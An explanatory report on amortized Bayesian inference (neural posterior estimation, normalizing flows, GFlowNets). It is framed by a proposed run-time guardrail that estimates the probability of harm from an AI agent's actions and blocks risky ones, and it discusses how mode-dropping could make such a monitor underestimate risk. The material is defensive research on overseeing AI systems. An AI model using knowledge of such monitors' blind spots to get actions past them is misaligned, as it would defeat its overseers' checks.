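# Amortized Bayesian inference for intractable posteriors and its use in safety-relevant decisions

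## What is an intractable posterior, and why would a safety decision need one?

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and updates those probabilities using the data. The updated probabilities are the posterior. Statisticians can't calculate the posterior exactly for most models of interest, so they approximate it. Amortized inference is a fairly recent way of doing this. It trains a neural network in advance, which takes a fair amount of computation, so that approximating each later posterior takes very little. Some AI safety researchers want to use it to estimate, before an AI system acts, how likely the action is to cause harm.

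The difficulty of computing posteriors is as old as Bayesian inference. On 23 December 1763, Richard Price read to the Royal Society an essay by the late Thomas Bayes, who had asked how probable it is, after observing some successes and failures, that the unknown success rate lies between two given values. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022), in *Computing Bayes*, point out that Bayes had an exact formula for his posterior, but calculating this probability required an integral that he could solve only when the successes or the failures were few. Otherwise he could give only upper and lower bounds.

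### Prior, likelihood, evidence, posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the word theory, written τ, for one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the data arise, harmful outcomes included. Each theory starts with a prior probability P(τ), its plausibility before the data. Its likelihood P(D | τ) is the probability that the theory gives to the data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

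P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / P(D)

The denominator P(D), called the evidence, is the sum of prior times likelihood over every theory under consideration. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an AI system proposes to open a valve in a water plant, and there are three competing theories of how the plant works. The theories have equal priors, and their likelihoods are in the ratio 14:5:1. The equal priors cancel, so the posteriors are 14/20, 5/20 and 1/20, or 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

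| Theory | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm from the action | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 1/3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.042, which is the posterior predictive probability of harm, the average of all the theories' predictions weighted by the posterior. If the system had used only the best-fitting theory, its estimate would have been 0.01, about a quarter of that. About 70 per cent of the averaged risk comes from theory C, which has a posterior probability of only 5 per cent.

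More data will not always settle such a disagreement. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two correlated variables, X and Y. In general, no amount of passive observation can show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. But the two theories predict different results when someone intervenes to change X, and an action is an intervention of this kind.

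Bengio and colleagues describe the situation as a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. If the members vote and the correct one is in the minority, the committee can approve something dangerous. How cautious to be about the minority depends on the decision rule, which is discussed later. Every rule that Bengio and colleagues consider uses the posterior weights as an input, except a benchmark that is given the true theory.

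### A sum with too many terms

With three theories, the evidence is a sum of three terms, but the number of terms grows very quickly when the theories are causal diagrams. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop, and it can represent which variables directly cause which. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* gives 25 DAGs on 3 nodes, 29,281 on 5, and about 4.2 × 10^18 on 10. Scoring every ten-node graph at a billion graphs a second would take about 130 years. *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018) compares the count for 21 nodes, around 10^80, to the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly the same.

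Scoring a single graph can be easy. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, a closed formula measures how well a graph fits the data, averaged over the strengths of its arrows. A researcher can therefore work out which of any two graphs is more probable, and by how much. But she cannot compute the absolute probability of either by brute force, because that requires summing over all possible graphs.

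Exact averaging is feasible if the graphs are trees or if the causal order of the variables is already known, according to *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (2012). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) reviews another result: when the score has the right structure, the probability of a single arrow can be computed in time proportional to d × 2^d for d nodes. For ten nodes that is about 10,000 steps, times some constant, which is far fewer than enumerating every graph would take. But the time still grows exponentially, so exact computation becomes infeasible at a larger number of nodes.

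There are even more hypotheses to consider when each one is a passage of text, such as the unseen reasoning that links a question to its answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 passages of just twenty tokens. Continuous unknowns pose the same problem, but with an integral instead of a sum. A grid with ten points along each of twenty dimensions has 10^20 points at which to evaluate the integrand.

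### A likelihood that nobody can evaluate

The other obstacle can appear even with only two hypotheses. Many scientific models exist only as simulators, which generate synthetic data from a set of parameters but provide no formula for how probable a given data set is under those parameters.

*GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) uses cosmology as an example. To predict how matter spreads through the universe, cosmologists start a simulation from a random pattern of tiny density fluctuations and let gravity act on it. The same cosmological parameters yield a different map on every run because the starting pattern differs. The likelihood of the map that telescopes recorded is an integral over every possible starting pattern, every random step in placing the galaxies and every source of noise, a space with millions of dimensions. The simulator easily draws samples from this distribution but never computes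 the density. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls the posterior of such a model "doubly intractable" because neither the likelihood nor the normalising integral can feasibly be computed.

An older workaround, approximate Bayesian computation, runs the simulator at parameters drawn from the prior and keeps the runs whose output is close enough to the real observation. Amerio notes that the share of runs it keeps drops sharply as the number of dimensions in the data grows.

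If only the evidence cannot be computed, a researcher can still compare hypotheses by prior times likelihood, which is all the two standard approximation methods need. Neither method works in its ordinary form when the likelihood itself cannot be computed.

### Approximating one posterior at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the sum by taking a random walk among the hypotheses. Metropolis, the Rosenbluths and the Tellers introduced the method in a 1953 paper on interacting particles, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. At each step, the algorithm proposes a random move to another hypothesis and divides that hypothesis's prior times likelihood by the current one's. If the ratio is 1 or more, the algorithm makes the move. If the ratio is less than 1, it moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays put. Hastings added a correction factor for proposals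 that are more likely in one direction than in the reverse. The evidence would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels and doesn't need to be computed.

We can check this Metropolis–Hastings step on the valve example. Suppose each step proposes one of the other two theories at random. A proposal to go from A to C succeeds with probability 1/14, and a proposal to go from C to A always succeeds. Since 0.70 × 1/14 = 0.05 × 1, moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends 70 per cent of its time at A and 5 per cent at C. The same calculation works for B. Averaging the harm probability over the theories visited gives 0.042 in the long run, but getting close to that figure can take many steps. A thousand independent draws from this posterior would leave a standard error of about 0.004, and successive steps of a chain are correlated, which,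 as Martin and colleagues note, makes the error larger.

The main difficulty for MCMC is the distance between good hypotheses. A mode is a region where the posterior is high, and most chains move only to near neighbours. Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025), in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, explain that such a chain gets stuck because crossing between modes takes many downhill steps in a row through the improbable region between them. The chain may reject any of these steps, but it accepts every proposed step back up. The crossing time typically grows exponentially as the modes move apart or the number of dimensions increases. Suppose that theories A and C differ in many details, and that every theory halfway between them is a million times less probable than A. A chain that starts at A and changes one detail at a time then has about a one-in-a-million chance of accepting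 a move into that gap, and if it does, it will probably move straight back. The chain will look settled on A and B, and its estimate of the risk of opening the valve will be 0.013 instead of 0.042.

Long jumps help if we already know where the modes are, but the jumps must still fit the target closely. For a bell-shaped target in 100 dimensions, a formula from Łatuszyński and colleagues implies that proposals with 10 per cent too much variance in each dimension need on the order of a hundred steps, whereas perfectly matched proposals would need one.

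Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimisation. The researcher picks a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over theories drawn from q, of log q(τ) − log P(τ | D). Bayes' rule splits the last term into log P(τ) + log P(D | τ) − log P(D). The evidence, P(D), does not depend on q, so the optimiser can ignore it here too. The rest of the average, with its sign flipped, is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A region where q puts no probability contributes nothing to the average, and Jain and colleagues warn that variational methods tend to drop most of the modes for this reason. In the valve example, a q that leaves out theory C and keeps A and B in proportion has a divergence of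 only 0.05, against 0.36 for one that keeps A alone. Despite that small divergence, leaving out C makes the estimated risk of harm more than three times too low, the same error as the stuck chain's.

Both methods approximate the posterior for one particular data set. The likelihood of D enters every acceptance ratio and every step of the optimisation, so a new observation shifts the score of every theory. With MCMC, the analyst usually then repeats the entire procedure from scratch, according to *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024). Starting the new run where the old one ended may save time, but it gives a chain that missed theory C no better path to it.

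### The deadline on a run-time check

An astronomer with one catalogue of galaxies can wait all weekend for a Markov chain to run, but the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has to operate at run time, because nobody can test an AI system beforehand on every possible pair of query and output. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In their small experiment, it runs every time the agent chooses an action, and each result the agent observes changes the posterior for the next step. The experiment has only 1,024 theories, indexed by strings of ten binary digits, which is few enough to enumerate, but any serious model of the world would be larger.

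A check made before each action must finish in the time available before that action. If evaluating one theory against the data takes a hundredth of a second and a chain needs 100,000 steps, the computation takes about 17 minutes. That may be tolerable for a decision about where to build a dam, but not for an agent that issues several commands a minute.

If the data stay fixed, a developer can run MCMC for weeks before deployment and store a few thousand theories drawn from the posterior. At run time, the system then only has to compute the harm probability under each stored theory. This works because Bengio and colleagues assume that the proposed action carries no information about which theory is true once the data are given. The shortcut fails when the data include what the system has just observed, such as the last sensor reading or the reply to its last command. Each check then requires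 a new posterior, and this will be the case most of the time for an agent acting in the world.

Bengio and colleagues list tractable estimation of the posterior as the second of six open problems at the end of their paper. Their "plausible answer" is amortized inference, which trains a neural network to do the estimation quickly at run time. They cite work on causal structures and on language models as a sign that this is feasible, and they expect MCMC to "complement and aid amortization". A trained network typically returns a fit within a fraction of a second, according to *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024), but its accuracy is harder to guarantee. Falet, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Delta-AI* that amortized samplers offer guarantees on how long a sample takes, but that they too can lose modes. The last of Bengio and colleagues' six problems is how to correct conservatively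 for the errors that a learned estimator will make.

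## How does a network trained in advance return a posterior in one pass?

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) turns inference into supervised learning. A simulator can supply as many problems with known answers as the developer wants, and a network trained on them can then handle the real problem, where nobody knows the answer. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, divide the work into a training stage and an inference stage. With θ for the unknown quantities and D for a data set, it goes like this:

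1. Draw θ from the prior P(θ).
2. Run the simulator with that θ to produce D.
3. Feed D to the network, which outputs a distribution q(θ | D). The penalty is −log q(θ | D), evaluated at the θ from step 1, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with thousands or millions of simulated pairs.
5. Feed in the real data and read off q.

Only step 5 happens at run time. None of the steps evaluates the prior or the likelihood, so NPE also works for models that exist only as simulators.

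### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose θ is a coin's unknown probability of heads, the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and each data set is ten tosses. Under this prior every count from 0 to 10 heads is equally likely, so out of 110,000 simulated coins about 10,000 will give exactly seven heads. Their values of θ vary, because coins with θ near 0.5 or 0.9 can also give seven heads. These values follow the Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^7 × (1 − θ)^3. It has a mean of 0.667, and its central 90 per cent runs from 0.44 to 0.86. This distribution is the exact posterior for seven heads, and a well-trained network should return it.

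The penalty alone pushes the network toward this formula, which it is never given. For the input "seven heads", reporting Beta(8, 4) gives an average penalty of −0.64 (penalties can be negative because a density can exceed 1). Reporting the uniform prior would give an average of 0. Reporting Beta(71, 31), the right answer for 70 heads in 100 tosses, would be overconfident and give an average of 2.23, much worse than the prior.

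The general proof takes three lines. The quantity that training minimises is the average penalty over simulated pairs:

L(q) = E over θ from P(θ), then D from P(D | θ), of [−log q(θ | D)]

Drawing θ first and then D gives the same pairs, in the same proportions, as drawing D first from the evidence P(D) and then θ from the posterior P(θ | D). So the order of the averages can be swapped:

L(q) = E over D from P(D), then θ from P(θ | D), of [−log q(θ | D)]

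Adding and subtracting log P(θ | D) inside the average splits it in two:

L(q) = E over D of [KL(P(θ | D) ‖ q(θ | D))] + E over D of [H(P(θ | D))]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to q, and H is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of its spread. The entropy term doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when q is the true posterior for every data set the simulator can produce. In the coin example the entropy term is −0.64, and the losses of the two wrong answers exceed it by their divergences, 0.64 and 2.87.

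The swap in the second line makes NPE practical because it removes the need to sample from the posterior or evaluate it. Each simulated θ is already an exact draw from the posterior given its D. But the proof assumes unlimited simulations, an optimiser that finds the minimum, and a network flexible enough to represent every posterior. It also covers only data the simulator could have generated. A later section deals with what happens when real data differ.

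### Summary networks and inference networks

Most estimators consist of two networks trained together. A summary network compresses the data into a short, fixed-length list of numbers, and an inference network turns that list into a distribution over θ. For the coin, the number of heads and the number of tosses would be a perfect summary. If the summary leaves out information about θ, the best possible q is the posterior given the summary, which uses less information than the posterior given the data.

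The summary network's architecture should fit the structure of the data. The order of coin tosses doesn't matter, so a suitable network gives the same output for any order. DeepSets does this by processing each observation separately and pooling the results, while a transformer lets the observations interact before pooling. A time series needs a network that takes order into account. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Python library for amortized inference, recommends a summary at least two to four times as long as the list of unknowns.

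For the inference network, a common choice is a normalizing flow. This is an invertible function f, with the data as a second input, that maps values of θ to points on a standard bell curve. To sample from q, we draw a point from the bell curve and run f backwards. The density at a given θ is

q(θ | D) = N(f(θ; D)) × |det ∂f/∂θ|

where N is the bell curve's density and the last factor corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around θ. Training needs this density for the penalty, so designers restrict f to forms whose inverse and stretching factor are cheap to compute. The restriction has a cost: Kühmichel and colleagues warn that one-step flows can struggle with many dimensions and with several modes.

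Flow-matching and diffusion models drop the restriction, so the network can have any architecture. They also start from random noise, but they turn it into a draw from the posterior in many small steps, and the network outputs the direction of each step. This is slower because the network runs again at every step, so "one pass" is strictly true only of one-step models. Consistency models need only a few steps but give no density, which rules out the importance-sampling correction discussed later in the report.

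If there are only a few hypotheses, the inference network can be an ordinary classifier. For the three theories about the water plant, a developer would pick A, B or C at random, simulate data from that theory and train the network to name it. By the same derivation, the ideal classifier returns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C on the real data.

Kucharský and Bürkner combine a classifier with a flow to handle mixture models, in which each data point comes from one of K processes but which one is unknown. With N points there are K^N possible assignments of points to processes, or about 10^30 for 100 points and two processes. To avoid listing them all, the flow first draws the parameters of the processes, and the classifier then gives the probability that each point came from each process, given those parameters. When the points are independent, these separate probabilities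 define the distribution over all the assignments. The arrows in a causal graph can't be treated separately in this way, because whether one arrow may be added can depend on all the others.

Kühmichel and colleagues ran the full procedure on a model of predators and prey. Two differential equations with four unknown rates produce the population curves, and the simulator adds noise and keeps only some of the time points. They trained a summary network and a flow-matching network on 10,000 simulations, going through the set 80 times, which they say takes minutes even without a graphics processor. On fresh simulated data, the posterior variance of each rate was about 93 per cent smaller than the prior variance, and the calibration error was between 0.008 and 0.021. These results are good, but they cover only four unknowns and data from the same simulator used for training. The researchers compared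 BayesFlow with two rival packages only by their features, so we can't tell from the paper which is the most accurate.

### Networks that skip the posterior

A prior-data fitted network outputs a prediction directly, without representing θ. Müller and colleagues showed in 2021 that a transformer can do this. The developer draws a hypothesis from the prior and uses it to simulate a data set plus one extra outcome. The network predicts the extra outcome from the data set, and the penalty is the negative log of the probability it gave to that outcome. The derivation above also holds with the outcome in place of θ, so the posterior predictive distribution minimises the expected penalty. After seven heads in ten tosses, the network should give the next head a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out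 that in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input, can be seen as the same kind of amortization.

This looks like a shortcut for a guardrail, which needs a probability of harm and may have no other use for a posterior over theories. For the valve, such a network should return 0.042, but it can't show how much each theory contributes to that figure. The figure could be the same whether every theory predicts a risk of about 4 per cent or one theory with a weight of 5 per cent predicts a 60 per cent risk. A rule meant to be cautious about minority theories has to distinguish these cases.

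### Forward and reverse divergence

The divergence in the NPE derivation averages over the true posterior, and it's known as the forward KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ q) = E over θ from P(θ | D) of [log P(θ | D) − log q(θ | D)]

Variational inference uses the reverse divergence described earlier, which averages over q instead.

In the valve example, if q gives theory C a probability of one in a thousand instead of 5 per cent, with A and B in the right proportion, the forward divergence is 0.15 and the reverse is 0.05. If q gives C one in a million, the forward divergence rises to 0.49, and it grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. The reverse divergence stays at 0.05, so a network trained on it is more likely to miss a mode than one trained on the forward divergence.

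A forward fit can instead put probability on hypotheses that the data contradict. If q is a single bell curve and the posterior has two separate peaks, the best forward fit stretches over both and puts much of its probability in the gap between them. The forward direction also favors coverage only on average over simulated data sets. If the data that point to theory C come up once in a million simulations, the network can approximate their posterior badly with almost no increase in its average penalty.

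Reverse KL can also be amortized. The network draws θ from its own q, and the penalty is log q(θ | D) − log P(θ) − log P(D | θ), averaged over many data sets. Unlike NPE, this requires a likelihood that can be evaluated, but the developer can train on real data with unknown θ instead of simulated data. GFlowNets, the subject of the next section, also train from a score that can be evaluated.

Mittal and colleagues compared the two objectives on estimating the means of bell curves and of clusters, and on linear and nonlinear regression and classification. They tried three architectures for each objective, with either a bell curve or a normalizing flow as the output. The results below are for a transformer with a flow, and lower is better in every column. The distances are squared Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of samples has to move to match another.

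| Problem | Measure | Prior | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of two clusters, 5 dimensions | Prediction error | 5.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Distance to MCMC samples | 4.01 | 1.20 | 3.00 | – |
| Linear regression, 100 features | Prediction error | 202.6 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 18.7 |
| | Distance to MCMC samples | 13.53 | 5.64 | 4.90 | – |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 features | Prediction error | 831.6 | 539.3 | 102.6 | 98.1 |
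| | Distance to MCMC samples | 36.46 | 36.32 | 36.00 | – |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that training with reverse KL gives better predictions than training with forward KL, especially with transformers and flows. The gap is very large in nonlinear regression, where the reverse-trained network comes close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based form of MCMC, without needing a new run for each data set.

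With the two clusters, however, swapping the labels explains the data equally well, so the posterior has a second, mirror-image mode. The forward-trained network found both modes. The reverse-trained network found only one but still had the lower prediction error, because both modes make the same predictions. In the valve example, by contrast, the theory that a network might drop predicts thirty times as much harm as its nearest rival. Good average predictions on benchmarks like these are therefore weak evidence that a network will keep a dangerous minority theory.

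The last row also gives reason for caution, because neither network's samples were much closer to the MCMC samples than draws from the prior were, although one network predicted well. This may be partly due to errors in the MCMC samples, since a chain can get stuck in one mode too, and Mittal and colleagues call the measure a crude proxy.

The transformer usually did best among the architectures. With reverse KL and a flow, its error on the 100-feature linear regression was 29.4, compared with 61.3 for a recurrent network and 76.4 for DeepSets. DeepSets' last place is surprising because its output, like the true posterior, doesn't depend on the order of the observations, while the recurrent network's output does.

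### What one training run can cover

People use the word "amortized" for three different savings, and only two of them help when new data arrive.

| One training run covers | When a new observation arrives | When the prior or likelihood changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many draws from one posterior | Retrain | Retrain | A flow fitted to one data set by variational inference |
| Many data sets from one model | Run the network again | Retrain | Standard NPE |
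| Many models and their data sets | Run the network again | Run the network again, within the trained range | Amortized Factor Inference Networks |

Amortizing over draws is useful when each draw would otherwise need a long Markov chain. But the network learns the posterior for only one data set, so the next sensor reading makes it out of date. A GFlowNet trained on the scores from a single data set has the same limitation. A guardrail for an agent that keeps receiving new observations needs at least amortization over data sets.

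A developer can train a network to approximate the likelihood instead of the posterior, and then change the prior without retraining. However, each data set still needs its own MCMC run, so Kühmichel and colleagues don't count this as fully amortized. They also describe a modest way to cover several models, by varying a setting such as the width of the prior during training and giving that setting to the network as an extra input.

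*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) goes further and makes the whole model an input. Its network, AFIN, receives a list with one entry for the prior and one for each observation's likelihood, each giving the distribution's type and parameters. The design copies a case with an exact solution, in which the prior and the likelihoods are all bell curves in the unknowns. Each of them then contributes a fixed set of numbers, and adding these up gives the posterior. AFIN learns what each entry should contribute, lets the entries interact through attention, adds up the contributions and converts the sum into a bell-shaped posterior.

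Training uses the NPE penalty, with an extra first step that draws a random model. Ko and Domke trained a network of 4.55 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on 12.8 million simulated problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations. Training took under 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Adding a new type of likelihood took about five more hours and did not affect the old types.

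The main test compared AFIN with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used kind of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets the length of its own moves, on 144 synthetic problems with one type of likelihood each and 36 that mixed several. A single AFIN pass took about 15 milliseconds, with errors of the same order as those of long variational fits. Given enough time, NUTS was more accurate on the mixed problems and on those with 16 unknowns and only one observation. In a separate calibration test, AFIN's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 87.5 per cent of the time, so it was slightly overconfident.

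Importance sampling, which reweights the draws from AFIN's answer, narrowed the gap. On 12 real data sets, AFIN with up to 500 million reweighted draws took 2 to 10 seconds per problem and ended with a lower error than any baseline at its largest budget. AFIN had some advantage in the timings because it ran on an A100 GPU, while NUTS ran on a single CPU core. Ko and Domke ran NUTS on a CPU because a preliminary comparison found it faster there than on a GPU.

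AFIN also beat NPE-PFN, which adapts a pretrained prior-data fitted network to estimate posteriors by giving it simulated examples as input. With 10,000 examples, NPE-PFN took 115 seconds per problem and its posterior means were off by 0.130 on average. AFIN took about a second and was off by 0.053. The comparison isn't quite fair, since AFIN had trained on these families of models and NPE-PFN had not.

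AFIN's main limitation for safety decisions is that it outputs a single bell curve, which can't show two separate modes however well the network is trained. Reweighting the draws can restore a second mode only if some of them land there. Ko and Domke suggest replacing the bell curve with a mixture or a flow. They also restrict AFIN to models with one shared set of unknowns, observations that are independent given those unknowns, and an explicit likelihood. A model of how a water plant or a computer network works would rarely meet these conditions.

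### When training pays for itself

Training costs a fixed amount, and each later inference saves the difference between an MCMC run and a pass through the network. The break-even number of data sets is

n = training time / (time per MCMC run − time per network pass)

If training takes 7,200 seconds, an MCMC run takes 60 seconds and a network pass takes a small fraction of a second, then the network and MCMC take the same total time after about 120 data sets. An agent that issues four commands a minute and observes a result after each would reach 120 data sets in half an hour.

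Training time has to include the simulations. If each of 10,000 simulations takes one second and they run one after another, the total rises to 17,200 seconds and the break-even point rises to 287 data sets. As Kucharský and Bürkner note, MCMC is usually the better choice for a single data set with a likelihood that is easy to compute.

Ko and Domke's timings can be used to estimate a real system's break-even point, where the time AFIN saves equals the time spent training it. On problems with more observations than AFIN had trained on, NUTS took 95 seconds on average, while AFIN with reweighting took a quarter of a second and had a lower error. With 24 hours of training, AFIN breaks even after about 910 such problems. On problems with more unknowns, NUTS took 308 seconds, which would put the break-even point at about 280 problems, but NUTS was also twice as accurate there, so the times are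 not for equally accurate results. Both NUTS times come from a test on an A100 graphics processor that used the slower of the paper's two NUTS implementations. A faster one would raise both break-even points.

Testing alone can require enough runs to reach the break-even number, so training a network may save time overall before the system makes its first real decision. To check whether a method's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, an analyst has to run it on many simulated data sets, usually hundreds according to Kühmichel and colleagues. At 60 seconds a run, MCMC takes five hours on 300 data sets, whereas a trained network takes seconds or minutes.

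With standard NPE, any change to the model, such as a new prior or a corrected simulator, requires another 7,200 seconds of training. A team that revises its model every fifty data sets therefore spends more time on training than it saves by avoiding MCMC. It might still choose amortization for a check that has to finish in one second, because an MCMC run takes 60 seconds.

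## How can a sampler be trained when only an unnormalised score is available?

Neural posterior estimation learns from simulated problems with known answers. Sometimes a developer has no such problems but can score any hypothesis. For example, given one real data set, she can compute prior times likelihood for any causal graph, but she has no graphs drawn from the posterior to train on. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample hypotheses using only their scores. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and used it to propose drug molecules.

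### Building an object step by step

A GFlowNet starts from an initial state, such as a graph with no arrows, and takes actions, such as adding an arrow, until it stops. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) is a neural network that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′. Each finished object x has a positive reward R(x), which here is its prior times its likelihood. The goal is to finish at x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the rewards. With this reward, Z is the evidence, P(D).

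Many routes can lead to the same object. A sampler can add a graph's five arrows in 120 different orders, and fifteen arrows in over a trillion. The probability of sampling a graph is the sum of the probabilities of all these orders, so a developer usually can't calculate it and compare it with the reward.

GFlowNets get around this with a backward policy P_B(s | s′), which assigns a probability to each state that could have come just before s′. For a five-arrow graph, a simple choice is to remove each arrow with probability 1/5. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares the process to water flowing through pipes. An amount Z enters at the initial state, the forward policy divides it at every junction, and R(x) flows out at each finished object x. The backward policy gives the share of water at a junction that arrived through each pipe. Developers can choose any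 positive backward policy, and for each choice exactly one forward policy produces the outflows R(x).

The smallest graph example has two nodes, A and B, and three possible graphs. Suppose the empty graph has reward 1, A→B has reward 2 and B→A has reward 3, so Z is 6. From the empty graph, the policy must stop with probability 1/6, add A→B with probability 1/3 and add B→A with probability 1/2. After adding one arrow it must stop, because a second would close a loop.

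### The balance conditions

Training needs a condition that a developer can check on a few sampled steps, without summing over routes. Let F(s) be the flow through state s, which equals Z at the initial state and R(x) at a finished object x. Detailed balance applies to a single action:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

For the action of adding A→B, the left side is 6 × 1/3 = 2. The right side is 2 × 1 = 2, because the empty graph is the only state from which the policy can reach A→B.

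The network normally has to estimate the flow F(s) for unfinished states. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) avoids this for causal graphs, where the policy may stop at any state. It replaces F(s) with the reward of s divided by the probability that the policy stops there.

Trajectory balance applies to a complete path from the initial state to x. Write P_F(path) for the product of the forward probabilities along it and P_B(path | x) for the product of the backward ones:

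Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x)

Subtrajectory balance applies the trajectory balance condition to any part of a path, replacing Z and R(x) with the flows at that part's first and last states. Detailed balance is the special case for a single step.

The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. Suppose an untrained policy gives each of the three actions in the example a probability of 1/3, and Z is already at its correct value of 6. Stopping then has a flow of 2 but a reward of 1, so its loss is 0.48. Adding B→A has a flow of 2 but a reward of 3, so its loss is 0.16. Adding A→B has a flow and a reward of 2, so its loss is zero. Gradient descent therefore makes stopping less likely and B→A more likely.

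If the loss is zero on every path, the sampler produces each x with probability proportional to its reward R(x). When the trajectory balance equations are summed over all paths that end at x, the left side becomes Z times the probability of finishing at x. The right side becomes R(x), because a walk backward from x must return to the initial state by some path, so the backward probabilities add up to 1. The probability of finishing at x is therefore R(x)/Z. These probabilities also add up to 1 over all x, so the learned Z must equal the total reward. Detailed balance gives the same result, because multiplying its equations along a path cancels every flow between the two ends.

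The conditions differ in how quickly they train a network. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that with detailed balance, an error at the end of a path takes many updates to reach the early actions. Trajectory balance corrects the whole path at once, but its gradients can be noisier because they depend on long random paths. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) uses subtrajectory balance as a compromise between the two.

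### Training on paths from elsewhere

The balance conditions must hold on every path, so training can be off-policy, with paths drawn from any source that gives every path some probability. A tempered policy flattens the forward policy's probabilities so that unlikely actions come up more often. Another option is to choose some actions uniformly at random. A replay buffer stores earlier paths, often those with high rewards, and reuses them. MCMC can also supply paths, as a later section explains.

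Training a GFlowNet only on its own samples amounts to a form of variational inference. Whitammer and colleagues prove that, with a fixed backward policy and a known Z, the average gradient of trajectory balance points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between the forward and backward path distributions. Like other methods that minimise reverse KL, this training therefore tends to drop modes.

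The valve example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a GFlowNet picks one of the three theories in a single step. It gives theory C a probability of one in a million instead of the correct 5 per cent, gives A and B the right relative probabilities, and has learned a Z that fits those two. The loss on C is about 118. Averaged over the network's own samples, the loss is only 0.0001, because the network almost never samples C. Averaged over theories picked uniformly, it is 39. If one path in a hundred picks its theory uniformly, C comes up about once in 300 paths, and the error becomes easy to detect. But if building C takes twenty yes-or-no choices, the same amount of random exploration produces it only about once in 100 million paths.

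GFlowNets are also closely related to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent both for its results and for keeping its choices random. If the only reward for results is log R(x) at the end, the optimal agent takes each path with probability proportional to R(x). A five-arrow graph can be reached by 120 paths, so the agent samples it 120 times too often relative to the empty graph. *Generative Flow Networks* traces the method's origin to shortcomings of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as a way to sample.

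Tiapkin and Naumov (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that adding log P_B(s | s′) to the reward at each step removes the problem. The probability of a path then becomes proportional to R(x) × P_B(path | x), which sums to R(x) over all the paths to x. They found that, with this change, standard algorithms for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning could compete with GFlowNet training. The correction is unnecessary when each object has only one path, as with text written from left to right.

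### Do GFlowNets avoid the mixing problem?

A trained GFlowNet builds every sample from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross the improbable region between two modes as a Markov chain does. Whitammer and colleagues present this as an advantage over MCMC, with the search moved into training. But the network still has to sample the modes during training or extrapolate their locations from the structure of what it has already visited.

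One test of GFlowNets used two grids with high rewards near the corners and a wide trough between them, where the reward is as low as 0.001. All the GFlowNets reached a low error, while the error of MCMC was too large to fit on the chart. But each grid had 4,096 cells, and training used up to a million paths, or about 240 per cell. That is enough to find every mode by brute force, so the test doesn't settle whether a GFlowNet can find separated modes without it.

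GFlowNets have more trouble with larger problems. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they often get trapped in the modes they find early. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) explains why this can reinforce itself. The policy rarely samples paths to hard-to-reach modes, so those paths contribute little to the gradient, and the policy shifts further toward the modes that are easy to reach.

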